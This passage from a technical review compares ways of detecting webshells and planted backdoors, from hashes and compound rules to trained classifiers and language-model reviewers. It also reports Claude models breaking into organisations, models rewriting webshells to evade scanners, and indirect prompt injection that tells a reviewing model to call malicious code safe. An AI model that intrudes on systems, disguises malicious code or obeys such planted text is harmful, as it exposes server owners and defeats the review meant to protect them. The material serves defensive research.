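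AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. This is only partly reassuring, because victims may not notice such activity. Anthropic's July report describes three organisations that Claude models broke into. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion.

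## Detecting webshells from file contents with rules and trained classifiers

A server owner who misses a break-in may still find a webshell the intruder left on disk, because a scanner can check the files long afterwards.

Scanners differ in how much of a program's structure they analyze. The simplest compare bytes and process a PHP script the same way as a photograph, while the most elaborate trace a value through a program's functions and branches. Deeper analysis can detect webshells disguised in more ways, but it is usually slower and doesn't necessarily produce fewer false alarms.

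### Hashes and byte patterns

A file hash is a short value computed from all of a file's bytes. The scanner computes each file's hash and looks it up in a list of the hashes of known webshells. A match almost certainly means the files are identical, so false alarms are very rare. But changing a single byte, even in a comment, produces a different hash.

Hashes nevertheless worked well for years. Ryan MacDonald explains in *AI-Generated Webshells* that most intruders installed the same few public webshells. MacDonald develops Linux Malware Detect (maldet), a free scanner for web servers that dates from 2005.

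A scanner can also keep a list of hashes of harmless files and skip any file that matches. This has the same weakness, because a plugin file no longer matches once a customer edits one line of it, and every new release of the plugin needs a new entry.

A byte pattern is a piece of text from inside a file, such as a particular chain of function calls. It still matches if an intruder changes other parts of the file, but not if the intruder rewrites that piece. Even a change in capitalization can prevent a match, because PHP ignores case in function names but a scanner that compares exact bytes does not.

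Some patterns target features that disguise malicious code, such as excessive joining of short strings and oddly placed comments. Wordfence, which makes a security plugin for WordPress, added dozens of signatures for such features, according to its *Threat Actors Using Obfuscation in Attempt to Evade Detection* (2023). Its *Know Your Malware Part Two* claims that certain combinations of these features identify malware with very few false positives, but gives no rate.

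### Compound rules

Any single pattern tends to be too broad or too narrow. A rule that fires on every decoding function will flag mail programs, while a rule that requires one exact chain of calls will miss a slightly different chain. A compound rule fires only when several kinds of indicator occur together:

```
raise an alarm if the file contains
    at least one name of an input channel
    and at least one name of a decoding function
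    and at least one name of an execution sink
```

MacDonald's *Compound Signatures* explains how maldet applies such rules. Maldet first searches the files once for each distinct pattern, even if many rules use it, and records which files contain it. It then checks each rule against those records. A rule can also require a minimum number of matches, such as any two of five signs of obfuscation.

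The rule above checks that the parts are present but not whether they are connected. A large plugin that reads a contact form in one function, decodes an email in another and runs a backup command in a third would match it, even though nothing a visitor typed could reach the command.

MacDonald reports that maldet's own engine detected 36.7% of threats and ClamAV, a free antivirus program, detected 17.4%. He doesn't describe the sample, so it is hard to tell how far the comparison applies to other servers. According to MacDonald's project site (rfxn, 2026), maldet checks hashes first, then byte patterns and compound rules, and then runs ClamAV, rules in the widely used YARA language and checks for obfuscated text.

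### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a text uses its characters. If *p(u)* is the share of the text that consists of character *u*, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u),

where the sum covers every character that occurs. In the string `abacabad`, half the characters are *a*, a quarter are *b*, and *c* and *d* account for an eighth each. The terms are ½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 3 and ⅛ × 3, which add up to 1.75 bits. The string `aaaaaaaa` has an entropy of 0, and `abcdefgh`, which uses eight characters equally, has an entropy of 3.

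Ordinary code uses spaces and common letters far more often than other characters, which keeps its entropy low. Compressed or encrypted data uses all byte values about equally often, so its Base64 encoding uses the 64 symbols almost equally often and has an entropy close to log₂ 64, or 6 bits per character. A long block of encoded text therefore raises the entropy score of the file that contains it.

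Legitimate files can score high for the same reasons. Some contain encoded images or fonts, and some software companies encode their code to protect a licence. Minification, which removes spaces and shortens names so that files load faster, also removes much of the repetition that keeps entropy low.

Webshells can also have low entropy. A text of *n* characters can't have an entropy above log₂ *n*, so a one-line script of 32 characters scores at most 5. A long webshell in plain code, with readable names and comments, has roughly the same entropy as any other script. Entropy also doesn't depend on the order of the characters, so it can't be used to tell whether a script runs what a visitor sends.

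### Six scanners on the same files

In *Distilling Benign Knowledge with Fine-Grained AST Fragments*, Gao, Chen and colleagues compared six scanners on 132,333 harmless PHP files and 50,063 malicious ones. Most of the harmless files came from popular website software on GitHub, and most of the malicious ones came from a cloud computing company.

| Scanner | Main method | Webshells caught | Harmless files flagged |
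|---|---|---:|---:|
| ShellSweep | entropy | 97% | 97.10% |
| BackdoorMan | decoding, then a search for malicious behaviour | 94% | 9.46% |
| PHP-malware-finder | decoding, then YARA rules | 69% | 0.89% |
| CloudWalker | static and dynamic analysis | 41% | 0.67% |
| PHP-malware-scanner | text rules | 35% | 0.21% |
| ClamAV | general antivirus | 5% | under 0.01% |

ShellSweep has the highest recall in the table, but it flagged a slightly higher share of harmless files than of webshells. A flagged file was therefore no more likely to be a webshell than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues suggest that the default threshold was too low, so the result applies to ShellSweep's default settings and doesn't rule out other uses of entropy.

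The other scanners show the usual tradeoff between recall and false alarms. According to Gao and colleagues, the industry accepts at most one false alarm per 10,000 harmless files. Only ClamAV met that standard, and it missed about 95% of the webshells, probably because it focuses on other kinds of malware. Five of the six scanners had built-in lists of harmless files. These lists would help more with popular software than with code a company wrote for itself, so false-alarm rates may be higher on a real server.

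### Tracing data from the request to the sink

A scanner can avoid some of the false alarms of compound rules by checking whether the parts are connected. Data-flow tracing, also called taint analysis, marks every value that comes from a request and follows the marks through the program:

```
a = a field of the request     a is marked
b = decode a                   b is marked, because it came from a
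c = a fixed piece of text      c is not marked
run c as a command             no alarm
run b as a command             alarm
```

Renaming variables or adding helper functions does not affect tracing, provided the scanner can follow the calls. A good tracer would not flag a plugin whose contact form input never reaches its backup command.

The scanner has to parse the program first, which is difficult in PHP because a script can build function names and load other files while it runs. Gao and colleagues' parser helps by running common decoding functions on fixed text and putting the results into the program before analysing it. It can't do this for text that arrives only with a request.

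Tracing also produces false alarms. Gao and colleagues describe a harmless program that lets the user choose an export format. The program checks that the choice contains only letters, cleans it further, then inserts it into a short piece of code and runs that code. The tracer correctly followed the user's input to the sink but did not account for the checks that made it safe.

In the antivirus system that Gao and colleagues observed, running files in a sandbox accounted for 54% of false alarms, tracing for 36%, and the rule engine for 0.01%. These shares are not error rates, because an engine that rarely raises an alarm will contribute few false ones.

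### A simple trained classifier

An analyst who writes a rule has to know what to look for. A trained classifier derives its own criteria from files that people have already labelled as webshells or harmless. Splunk's *The Final Shell* (2024) describes a simple example in ShellSweepX, a later relative of ShellSweep. It works in four steps:

1. A small program on each server measures the entropy of scripts and sends those in a chosen range to a central machine.
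2. The central machine turns each file into a list of up to 5,000 numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary.
3. A formula combines the numbers into a verdict.
4. YARA rules check the file separately, to catch known webshells that the formula misses.

The second step uses a method called TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one file but rare in others. In its basic form, the number for a word is

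(times the word appears in the file) × log(number of training files / number that contain the word).

A word that appears in every file gets a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0. A decoding function that appears in few training files gets a high weight wherever it occurs.

The third step is logistic regression. During training, the computer assigns each word a coefficient, positive if the word is typical of webshells and negative if it is typical of harmless files. To classify a new file, it multiplies each of the file's numbers by the corresponding word's coefficient and adds the results to a constant. It then converts the sum *z* into the probability that the file is a webshell, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

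Suppose the constant is −3 and the names of a sink and a decoder add 2.5 and 1.5. The sum is 1 and the probability is 73%, so the classifier flags the file. If the same file also contains ordinary website code that contributes −2, the sum falls to −1 and the probability to 27%, so the classifier does not flag it. The classifier only adds up these contributions, so it cannot take into account that the two suspicious words are next to each other and the rest of the file is irrelevant.

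Splunk calls the model highly effective but gives no accuracy figure. The classifier can detect only the webshells that the entropy filter forwards to it. If the filter forwarded 80% of webshells and the classifier recognised 90% of those, the two together would catch 72%.

### Syntax trees, opcodes and graphs

Other classifiers work on a more structured version of the program. A syntax tree shows how statements and expressions nest inside one another, and it omits spacing and usually comments. Opcodes are the simple instructions that PHP translates a script into before running it. A control-flow graph connects each part of a program to the parts that can run next, so a classifier can examine paths that lead to a sink.

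*ShellForge* (Ding, 2026) compared classifiers that use syntax trees, opcodes or graphs on a public set of 5,001 webshells and 5,936 harmless scripts. All had F1 scores between 0.982 and 0.986. The test portion held about 1,090 files, so the difference in accuracy between the opcode and graph classifiers is roughly four files, which is too small to show that either representation is better. ShellPub, a commercial scanner that uses rules and code inspection, had almost no false alarms but detected only 80% of the webshells.

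Ding's own classifier combines source text, syntax trees and statistics, and scored 0.993. The statistics include entropy, line length and counts of risky function names. When the classifier used only these statistics, it caught just half of the webshells.

High scores of this kind are common in the field and not very informative. In their review, Ma and colleagues criticize early studies for using small private datasets, and some later ones for relying on features such as very long strings, which harmless files can also contain. A classifier may score well on a small private dataset because the webshells in it resemble one another.

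A small malicious addition to a large file is particularly hard to detect. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an intruder inserted one malicious line into a long list of interface texts. A classifier gave the whole file a harmlessness score of 54.2 and passed it, although the malicious code scored only 0.7 when tested alone. A coding agent that adds a backdoor to an existing application could produce the same kind of file, with a few hostile lines among thousands of ordinary ones.

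Gao and colleagues try to recognise harmless code rather than webshells. They cut the syntax trees of known software into small fragments and pass a new file only if all its fragments are already in the collection. An update that rearranges familiar code may still pass, but a single unfamiliar line sends the file to the ordinary scanner. When they combined this method with ShellSweep, false alarms fell by almost half and no additional webshells were missed.

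A cloud provider used the method to clear about 98% of some 100 million new PHP files a day. Experts reviewed disagreements between the method and the antivirus system over ten weeks and found no webshell that the method had cleared. Because they reviewed only disagreements, they would have missed any webshell that both systems cleared.

### MacDonald's case for compound rules

MacDonald argues in *AI-Generated Webshells* that models have not made signatures obsolete. His argument has four steps:

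1. A model can write the same webshell in endless different words, so hashes and exact byte patterns will miss most new copies.
2. However a webshell is worded, it must read input, optionally decode it, and pass it to an execution sink.
3. PHP offers only a small number of built-in names for each of these jobs. A model can put them inside functions with any name it likes but can't replace them.
4. A compound rule that looks for one name from each group will therefore match the new version as well as the old one.

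He illustrates this with an example rule that matches two versions of one webshell. The first is a single dense line, in the style of human intruders. The second is about eight times as long and splits the work across several functions, a style he attributes to models.

The first step is sound, and people could defeat exact signatures by rewriting code before language models existed. The other steps are weaker. MacDonald's example rule requires a decoding function, although he describes decoding as optional, so it would miss a webshell that runs plain commands. Without that requirement, the rule would match many more harmless programs. He concedes that even with it, the rule matches some legitimate plugins, and that maldet's actual rules add conditions such as the file's location and size.

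The claim that a model can't replace the built-in names also has exceptions, some of which MacDonald lists. Older versions of PHP can run code through a text-replacement function that is not on his main list of sinks. A script can also assemble a function's name while it runs, as the cookie-controlled webshells that Microsoft described did. MacDonald cites this technique as a reason byte patterns fail, but his compound rule would fail in the same way because it depends on the same literal names.

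The three parts may also be in separate files. A rule that examines one file at a time would then find only one part in each, and MacDonald accepts that the scanner would have to connect the files by other means, such as a shared folder or similar timestamps. He also lists commands that arrive encrypted. The rule would still detect a webshell that receives them, but it might not reveal what the intruder did with it.

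MacDonald develops maldet, the scanner he is defending, and supports his argument with examples rather than a measured sample. He doesn't report how many webshells he had models write, whether they worked, or how many maldet caught. *Linux Malware Detect 2.x* (MacDonald, 2026) states that maldet's signatures come from real attacks, but this doesn't show how well they work on new code.

### Tests with rewritten webshells

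*Large Language Models are Few-shot Generators* (Ma, Han and Zhou, 2024) reports that existing detectors missed 12% to 34% of the original webshells and 64% to 97% of the versions rewritten by language models. However, at most 55% of the rewritten versions still worked.

Ding's 2026 experiment is more informative about why detectors fail. Ding trained a model to produce webshell variants and collected 1,138 that evaded a detector. A second model removed the harmful behaviour from such variants but kept the obfuscation, producing 1,090 harmless scripts that looked suspicious.

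Classifiers trained only on the older public set were 52% to 59% accurate on these files, little better than guessing. They caught between 70% and 94% of the new webshells, but Ding's table implies that they also flagged between 59% and 85% of the harmless scripts. The classifiers had largely learned to recognise obfuscation, which was common to both the webshells and the harmless scripts.

Retraining on examples of both groups cut the share of harmless obfuscated scripts that Ding's classifier flagged from 86% to 2%, though F1 on the original test set fell slightly, from 0.993 to 0.981. The 2% figure may be too low. Ding describes the 1,090 scripts used to measure it as held out from training, but 1,090 is also the total number of harmless scripts collected for the retraining.

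The table seems to combine results from two different test sets, so the 85% accuracy that ShellPub's rules reached without retraining may not support MacDonald. A detector's precision, recall and accuracy together determine the ratio of harmless files to webshells in its test set. That ratio is 0.96 for the classifiers before retraining, which fits the new files alone, and about 1.14 for ShellPub, which fits the new files mixed with the much larger public set.

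If this is right, most of the webshells in ShellPub's test were old. Its recall on the old and new webshells together was 69%. If it caught 80% of the old ones, as it did in Ding's other test, it caught only about a quarter of the new ones. ShellPub and maldet use different rules, so this doesn't refute MacDonald, but it is a poor result for rules used against code that someone has trained a model to disguise.

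Few intruders would need to go to that trouble, and an agent that writes an unsafe maintenance page for a developer isn't trying to hide anything. Such a page would probably show the names of the input channel and the sink, so a compound rule that doesn't require a decoder, or a tracer, has a good chance of finding it. Ding also doesn't report how many variants still worked, and missing a broken webshell is less dangerous than missing a working one.

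Detecting new code depends largely on how quickly defenders obtain samples. MacDonald recommends updating signatures daily, and Ding's results suggest that trained classifiers need new examples just as much.

### Whether style can show that a model wrote a file

MacDonald lists several signs of model-written PHP:

- long, descriptive names for variables and functions;
- many small helper functions where a person would write one expression;
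- comments that explain the obvious;
- modern syntax, such as declared types, which may not work on the old PHP versions that many hacked servers run;
- a harmless cover story, such as an administration tool or a licence check.

He writes that the structural signs are consistent across models and prompts but gives no counts. The signs could plausibly distinguish AI-written webshells from traditional ones, which are often short and dense. They are much less useful for distinguishing them from ordinary software, because careful programmers also use descriptive names, small functions and comments. A person can also write a webshell in that style, and a model can write a terse one if asked.

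Research on attributing code to its author has gone well beyond such lists. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), a study of C programs, distinguishes between detecting whether a model or a person wrote the code and identifying which model wrote it. For the second task, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, gave 20 models the same 250 programming jobs, had each do every job ten times, and trained classifiers on the resulting 50,000 programs.

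The best classifier identified the right model 95.8% of the time among five GPT models and 88.5% of the time among all 20, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. Removing comments and shortening names lowered accuracy by only a few points, so the models apparently differ in how they organise a program and pass data through it, as well as in surface style. The training and test programs may have shared tasks, which would make the test easier, but one of the five-model classifiers lost only one or two points on 500 programs for new tasks.

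These results can't establish who wrote a webshell. Every program in the experiment came from one of the 20 models, so the classifier could not label a program as written by a person or a newer model. It would attribute even a webshell from 2010 to one of the 20. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is limited to known models, and add that someone could deliberately imitate a model's style. Their programs were also ordinary server-side JavaScript rather than malicious PHP.

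It is also hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code. Earlier tests of detectors gave optimistic results because they did not reflect real use, where detectors face unfamiliar models, unfamiliar languages and deliberately disguised code. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test set of two million code samples from 77 models, was a response to this problem. Detectors of AI-written prose have a similar problem. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), which studies layout as a clue to code's origin, notes that prose detectors trained on one family of models may fail on another. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that an apparently strong prose detector, at a usable threshold, labelled most human writing on unfamiliar topics as machine-made. Code detectors may behave differently, but a defender would need to test them on code like their own to find out.

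Code also often has no single author. *AICD Bench* includes a category for code that a person and a model produced together, and much of what coding agents write belongs in it. Even a perfect style detector would attribute the repaired webshell from the infected backup to a model, which would draw the owner's attention away from the earlier break-in.

### Whether a defender needs to know

A server's owner can decide whether to remove a webshell without knowing who wrote it, because the script gives the same access and needs the same clean-up either way.

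Authorship matters more when the owner's own agent may have written the file, because the agent may have made the same mistake elsewhere, or the instruction that misled it may still be in the project. The owner then needs to find the session that produced the file. A classifier that correctly identified the model would help little if every developer in the company used that model, but the transcript and version history can identify the session directly.

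Style may still help an investigator decide where to look first. A heavily commented script with modern syntax stands out in a folder of terse code from 2012, whether a model or a new employee wrote it. Style is much less suitable for estimating how much malware models write, because files wrongly attributed to models could make up most of the count, even at an error rate that is tolerable for choosing which file to open first.

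## Using language models to detect webshells and hidden backdoors

A language model can detect webshells without the thousands of labelled files needed to train a classifier. The defender puts the code into a prompt, asks whether it is a webshell or a legitimate script, and gets an answer, often with reasons. The model may also be able to infer what a script is for and whether running commands fits that purpose, which would help distinguish webshells from similar-looking scripts such as file managers and plugin updaters.

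### Seven models against trained classifiers

A study, first released in April 2025 and later revised, compared seven language models with four trained classifiers at detecting webshells, using a collection of 26,594 PHP scripts that included 4,929 webshells. The last column of the table gives each language model's F1 with the study's own method, Behavioral Function-Aware Detection (BFAD).

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with BFAD |
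|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 100.00% | 85.98% | 92.46% | 99.35% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 97.31% | 92.36% | 94.77% | 98.40% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 99.32% | 93.63% | 96.39% | 96.75% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-3B | 38.93% | 99.32% | 55.93% | 63.64% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 78.03% | 91.84% | 84.37% | 93.69% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 34.61% | 95.77% | 50.84% | 65.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 18.65% | 100.00% | 31.44% | 82.67% |

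Without BFAD, no language model matched the best trained classifier, a graph network. The best language model had an F1 of 96.39%. The graph network's reported F1 was 98.87%, though its precision and recall imply about 98.4%.

The percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 800 files. GPT-4's would result from missing 22 of 157 webshells and flagging none of 649 harmless scripts. The smallest model apparently flagged 641 of the 649 harmless scripts, so its perfect recall means very little. GPT-4's perfect precision is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 0.5%, far above the industry limit that Gao and colleagues cite, could check 649 harmless files without raising a false alarm.

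The BFAD paper attributes the pattern to which parts of the code the models rely on. Small models react to the names of risky functions, so they flag a harmless encryption library because it decodes Base64. Larger models use more of the surrounding code. This prevents many of these false alarms, but a webshell surrounded by plausible code can pass as legitimate.

Qwen-2.5-Coder-3B, which is specialised for code, had half the precision of the general model Qwen-2.5-3B. The two are the same size, so size can't be the whole explanation.

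### How BFAD chooses what the model reads

BFAD changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. It works in five steps:

1. It searches the file for functions in six categories: running system commands, running code, callbacks (functions that call another function by name), network communication, gathering information, and obfuscation or encryption.
2. It cuts out a window of code around each such function and merges windows that overlap.
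3. It adds some of the remaining code, up to a length limit, to give the model context.
4. It gives each type of function a weight according to how well it separates webshells from harmless files.
5. It uses those weights to find the most similar file in a labelled collection, and puts that file in the prompt as a worked example.

A simplified calculation with two types of function shows what the weights do. System-command functions appeared in 53.06% of webshells and 1.54% of harmless files, a difference of 51.5 percentage points. Callbacks appeared in 34.69% and 6.47%, a difference of 28.2 points. If *sᵢ* and *hᵢ* are the shares of webshells and harmless files that contain type *i*, a simple weight is

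wᵢ = (sᵢ − hᵢ) / Σ(sⱼ − hⱼ),

which gives 0.65 for system commands and 0.35 for callbacks. BFAD's published weights for the two types are further apart, at 0.207 and 0.079 of a total of 1 across all six categories.

To compare a new file with a possible example, let *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* be the number of times each file uses type *i*. A simple weighted similarity is

similarity = Σ wᵢ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ max(xᵢ, yᵢ).

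Suppose the new file has two system commands and three callbacks. Example A has two system commands and no callbacks, while example B has three callbacks and no system commands. With equal weights, B is more similar to the new file, scoring 0.60 to A's 0.40. With the weights above, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.45, so the model receives A, which also runs system commands.

### Where the improvement comes from

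The BFAD paper reports an average F1 gain of 13.82%, although the gains in its results table average 13.38 percentage points. Most of that average comes from the smallest model, which gained 51 points, while the other six gained about 7 on average. The paper also claims that three models outperformed the earlier detectors, but in the table only GPT-4 scores above the graph network's 98.87%.

They also tested the steps separately. When GPT-4 read only the extracted windows, its recall rose from 86% to 96%, but it also raised a few false alarms. Adding some of the remaining code removed the false alarms and raised recall to 96.8%. These results support the idea that surrounding code had interfered with detection.

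The worked example helped less than selecting the code did, and some examples made detection worse. A random example lowered GPT-4's F1 from 98.38% to 76.22%, and one chosen because its whole text was similar lowered it to 96.32%. An example chosen by its functions raised F1 to 99.01% with equal weights and 99.35% with BFAD's weights, a difference of about one webshell in a test of this size. GPT-4 caught about 20 more webshells with BFAD, about 17 because of the code selection and three because of the example.

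Selecting code before classifying it predates language-model detectors. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier trained detector that selected the most informative lines of long scripts, because neural networks handled very long input badly.

### Clues that would not exist on a real server

The webshells in the BFAD collection averaged 30,857 tokens and the harmless files 2,243. A detector could therefore classify many files correctly just by flagging long ones. None of the four trained classifiers in the comparison used length alone, so the results don't show how many. GPT-4 did better on shorter excerpts, which suggests that it did more than measure length, but a long webshell can still produce more excerpts than a short harmless script. A fairer test would pair webshells with harmless files of similar length.

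Some of the webshells had also been artificially obfuscated. If none of the harmless files were similarly obfuscated, the models could classify files as malicious just because they were obfuscated. Ding's trained classifier made this error until its training data included harmless obfuscated scripts, and including such scripts would also be a useful control for language models.

The test files may also have been in the models' training data. The webshells came from public collections, some of them well known. To reduce the overlap, the developers took harmless files only from projects with updates between October 2024 and 2025, but this did not reduce it for the webshells. The date limit could even help the models tell the two groups apart, if their training data included the old webshells but not the recent harmless code.

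Another problem is that the developers may have calculated BFAD's weights from the test files. The published function statistics fit 147 webshells and 649 harmless files, the same numbers that the smaller models' test results imply. This would have given BFAD an unfair advantage, though probably a small one, since equal weights did almost as well.

### Another webshell test, and newer models

In *A Modular and Model-Agnostic LLM Framework for PHP Webshell Detection*, Neupane, Ku and Lim (2026) tested models on 657 webshells and 657 harmless files. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, had a precision of 98.47% and a recall of 98.02%. DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which is about the same size, caught only 69% of the webshells. This is further evidence that a model's size doesn't determine which kind of mistake it makes.

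The Qwen model wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless files. On a server with 20 webshells among 10,000 scripts, it would catch nearly all 20 but raise about 150 false alarms, for a precision of around 11%. After fine-tuning on more webshells, it caught nine more webshells in the test but wrongly flagged 118 more harmless files.

Neupane and colleagues split long files into overlapping chunks and flag the whole file if the model flags any chunk. This keeps a webshell from being missed just because it is at the end of a long file, but it makes false alarms more likely. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless file of 50 chunks would have a 39% chance of being flagged.

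All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but tests of newer models cover related tasks. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested detectors on the kind of attack text that intruders send in web requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 112 of 117 attacks but also flagged 23 of 75 ordinary inputs. ModSecurity, a firewall that uses fixed rules, caught 113 attacks and flagged 15 ordinary inputs. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore did no better than fixed rules on this task, though reading a short request is different from reading a whole script.

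*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) is closer to the problem of an agent that leaves an unsafe page behind. It tested how well six models could find known flaws in the PHP code of WordPress plugins, including some that let a stranger run code. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the flaws, MiniMax M2.5 48% and Qwen 3.5 35%. According to the Berlin University Alliance's summary of the study, repeated runs sometimes gave different results, and the models reported many flaws that weren't there. Programmers had made the known flaws by accident, so these rates may not apply to deliberately hidden backdoors.

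### Malicious packages and very large files

A webshell is often a separate file, while a planted backdoor may be a few lines in a large, otherwise legitimate program. A reviewer looking for the backdoor has to read far more harmless code for each malicious line, and may not be able to read it all.

In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 512 files from npm JavaScript packages. Each file exceeded 25,000 tokens, and 166 were malicious. The models missed between 28% and 40% of the malicious files, depending on the model and the procedure, and wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless ones.

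Many of the misses occurred because files were too long for the model, not because it misjudged them. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and 14% to 31% of the files were too long to scan whole. The researchers counted these files as harmless because nobody could check them all by hand at the scale of npm. In one attack from June 2026, the intruders encoded their code as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers, producing a 4.5-megabyte file.

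The program CASHEWS shrinks such files before a model reads them. It decodes hidden code layer by layer, separates a package's own code from the libraries bundled with it, keeps the parts that could affect risky operations, and shortens very long names and strings. If the file is still too large, it sends the model the three most suspicious parts. With CASHEWS, the models missed 16% to 22% of the malicious files, and false alarms rose to at most 2.9%. Some of the malicious code they missed was in parts that CASHEWS had ranked lower.

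Decoding also changed the models' assessments. DeepSeek V4 Flash first classified one scrambled package as a probable commercial library, but after decoding, the model identified a licence-checking function that sent system details and licence credentials to an outside address. The researchers work with Socket, which sells package scanning, but they report the remaining misses.

Detection is easier in small packages, though the results vary widely. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports mean F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.99 for 13 models, with frequent false alarms. The study tested each configuration on only ten malicious and 93 harmless files, so a single miss lowered recall by ten percentage points. The harmless packages were also among the shortest available, with at most 260 lines.

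The models were worse at naming the specific malicious behaviour, with a weighted F1 of 0.48. Ryan and colleagues recommend using them to decide which packages a person should check first, but not to explain what a malicious package does.

A detector's usefulness also depends on its false-alarm rate. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that processed 91,949 packages from PyPI in 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. Each day, it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of packages would raise about 25 false alarms a day, roughly ten for each malicious package.

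One solution is to run a cheap scanner on everything and use a language model only on what it flags. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) recommends this to limit the cost. Its most accurate combination of detectors included a language model and had an F1 of 97.02%, compared with 95.15% for the best combination that ran entirely offline. Using the language model only on flagged packages also limits false alarms, but any malicious package the scanner misses never reaches the model.

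### Source changes and compiled programs

Developers who trust their existing code can review just the changes. Lily, the tool presented in *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026), does not use a language model but is a useful standard for comparison. It runs the old and new versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes, and raises an alarm if the new version behaves in a way that is both new and unusual for that program.

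Lily detected backdoored commits in 90% of trials and wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe commits. For whole releases, which can contain thousands or millions of changed lines, it detected 83% and wrongly flagged 4.3%. The commit test used only 13 backdoored commits, so the detection rate could easily differ for other projects. A language model that reviews changes would need a similarly low false-alarm rate, because each alarm can delay a project's work.

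Compiled programs are harder to review because compiling removes most of the names and structure that help a reader. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, from the software company Quesma, gives results for BinaryAudit, a set of 33 tasks for AI agents. Quesma's testers, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), inserted backdoors by hand into open-source network programs and then compiled the programs, as they explain in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. The agents received the compiled program and free tools that turn machine code into something closer to source code. In most tasks, the agents had to find the exact function that contained the backdoor.

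Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found 49% of the backdoors. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% at its highest reasoning setting but only 9% without it, so a model's name alone is a poor guide to its performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly reported backdoors in 17% of clean tests, while GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting reported none. Only some of the 33 tasks used clean programs, so a rate of 0% is not strong evidence that false alarms are rare.

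If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, a reviewer with Gemini's detection and false-alarm rates would raise about 350 alarms for every backdoor it found. Grabowski and colleagues reported false alarms in 28% of clean tests across the models they had tried by February 2026, and concluded that the agents were not ready for practical use. The leading models in the published results date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

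In one successful test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server in five minutes. The backdoor ran commands from an undocumented request header, much as a webshell would. The agent first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the server's libraries that used functions for starting system commands, traced one such call and examined the code around it. The function's name had survived compilation, and its mention of a debug header was a further clue.

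Claude Opus 4.6 failed to detect a backdoor that its testers considered obvious. They had changed dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it ran commands from incoming network packets. The agent found the right function and the call that ran the command, but treated that call as dnsmasq's normal way of running administrators' scripts. It never checked where the command came from. A data-flow tracer would have started with that check, so a defender could require an agent to trace the input of every execution sink before judging the sink harmless.

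### Whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots

A company may have one agent write its code and another model review it. The benefit depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose the agent writes an unsafe page in 5 of every 100 tasks, and the reviewer misses 20% of unsafe pages in general. If that rate also holds for the agent's pages, one unsafe page per 100 tasks gets through. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and misses 80% of the agent's unsafe pages, four get through.

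Models from one company plausibly share some assumptions, since they may share training data and methods. The tests above don't measure this, because none compares how well a model reviews its own code with how well it reviews another model's. Such a test would have two models write code for the same tasks, then have each review all the unsafe code from both.

Available evidence suggests that related models can make different mistakes. In Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, a BinaryAudit task that uses a program with no backdoor, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly reported no backdoor in every run, Opus 4.5 in a third of runs, and Sonnet 4 in none. This result covers only one program and measures false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the models would miss the same backdoors.

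Models from different companies can also miss the same flaw. In the study of WordPress plugins, all six models missed one known flaw, so a second reviewer from another company would not have helped. Misleading material can also fool models from different companies. AI Now's disguised program fooled both Claude Code and Codex during a security review, without any changes to the attack.

For that reason, the information given to a reviewing model may matter as much as which company made the model. If it includes the author's explanation that a page is for maintenance, the model may treat the lack of a login as normal. A model given only the code and the project's access rules may be less likely to repeat the author's assumption, but it may also raise more false alarms because it doesn't have the user's request.

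### When the file contains text for the reviewer

In the dnsmasq test, the agent came up with an innocent explanation for the backdoor on its own. An attacker can suggest one through the comments and function names in the file. The attacker can also include instructions for the reviewing model to report that the code is safe. This is indirect prompt injection, which works against a reviewer for the same reason it works against a coding agent.

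Noirot Ferrand and colleagues include such text among the attacks that a package scanner must expect. CASHEWS removes comments, shortens long names and strings, and labels the separate parts of the code before a model reads them. The error rates above cover the whole process, so they don't measure how much this step protects the model. The step also has a drawback, because comments and names sometimes help a reviewer notice that code does something other than what its description claims.

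A defender could keep both kinds of evidence by having the model review the file twice, once as written and once with comments removed and names made neutral. If the model labels the neutral version malicious but the original harmless, the original wording may have caused the difference, and a person should look at the code. A reviewing model also doesn't need the ability to run commands, which AI Now's attack relied on.

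## Checking an agent's tool calls and transcripts

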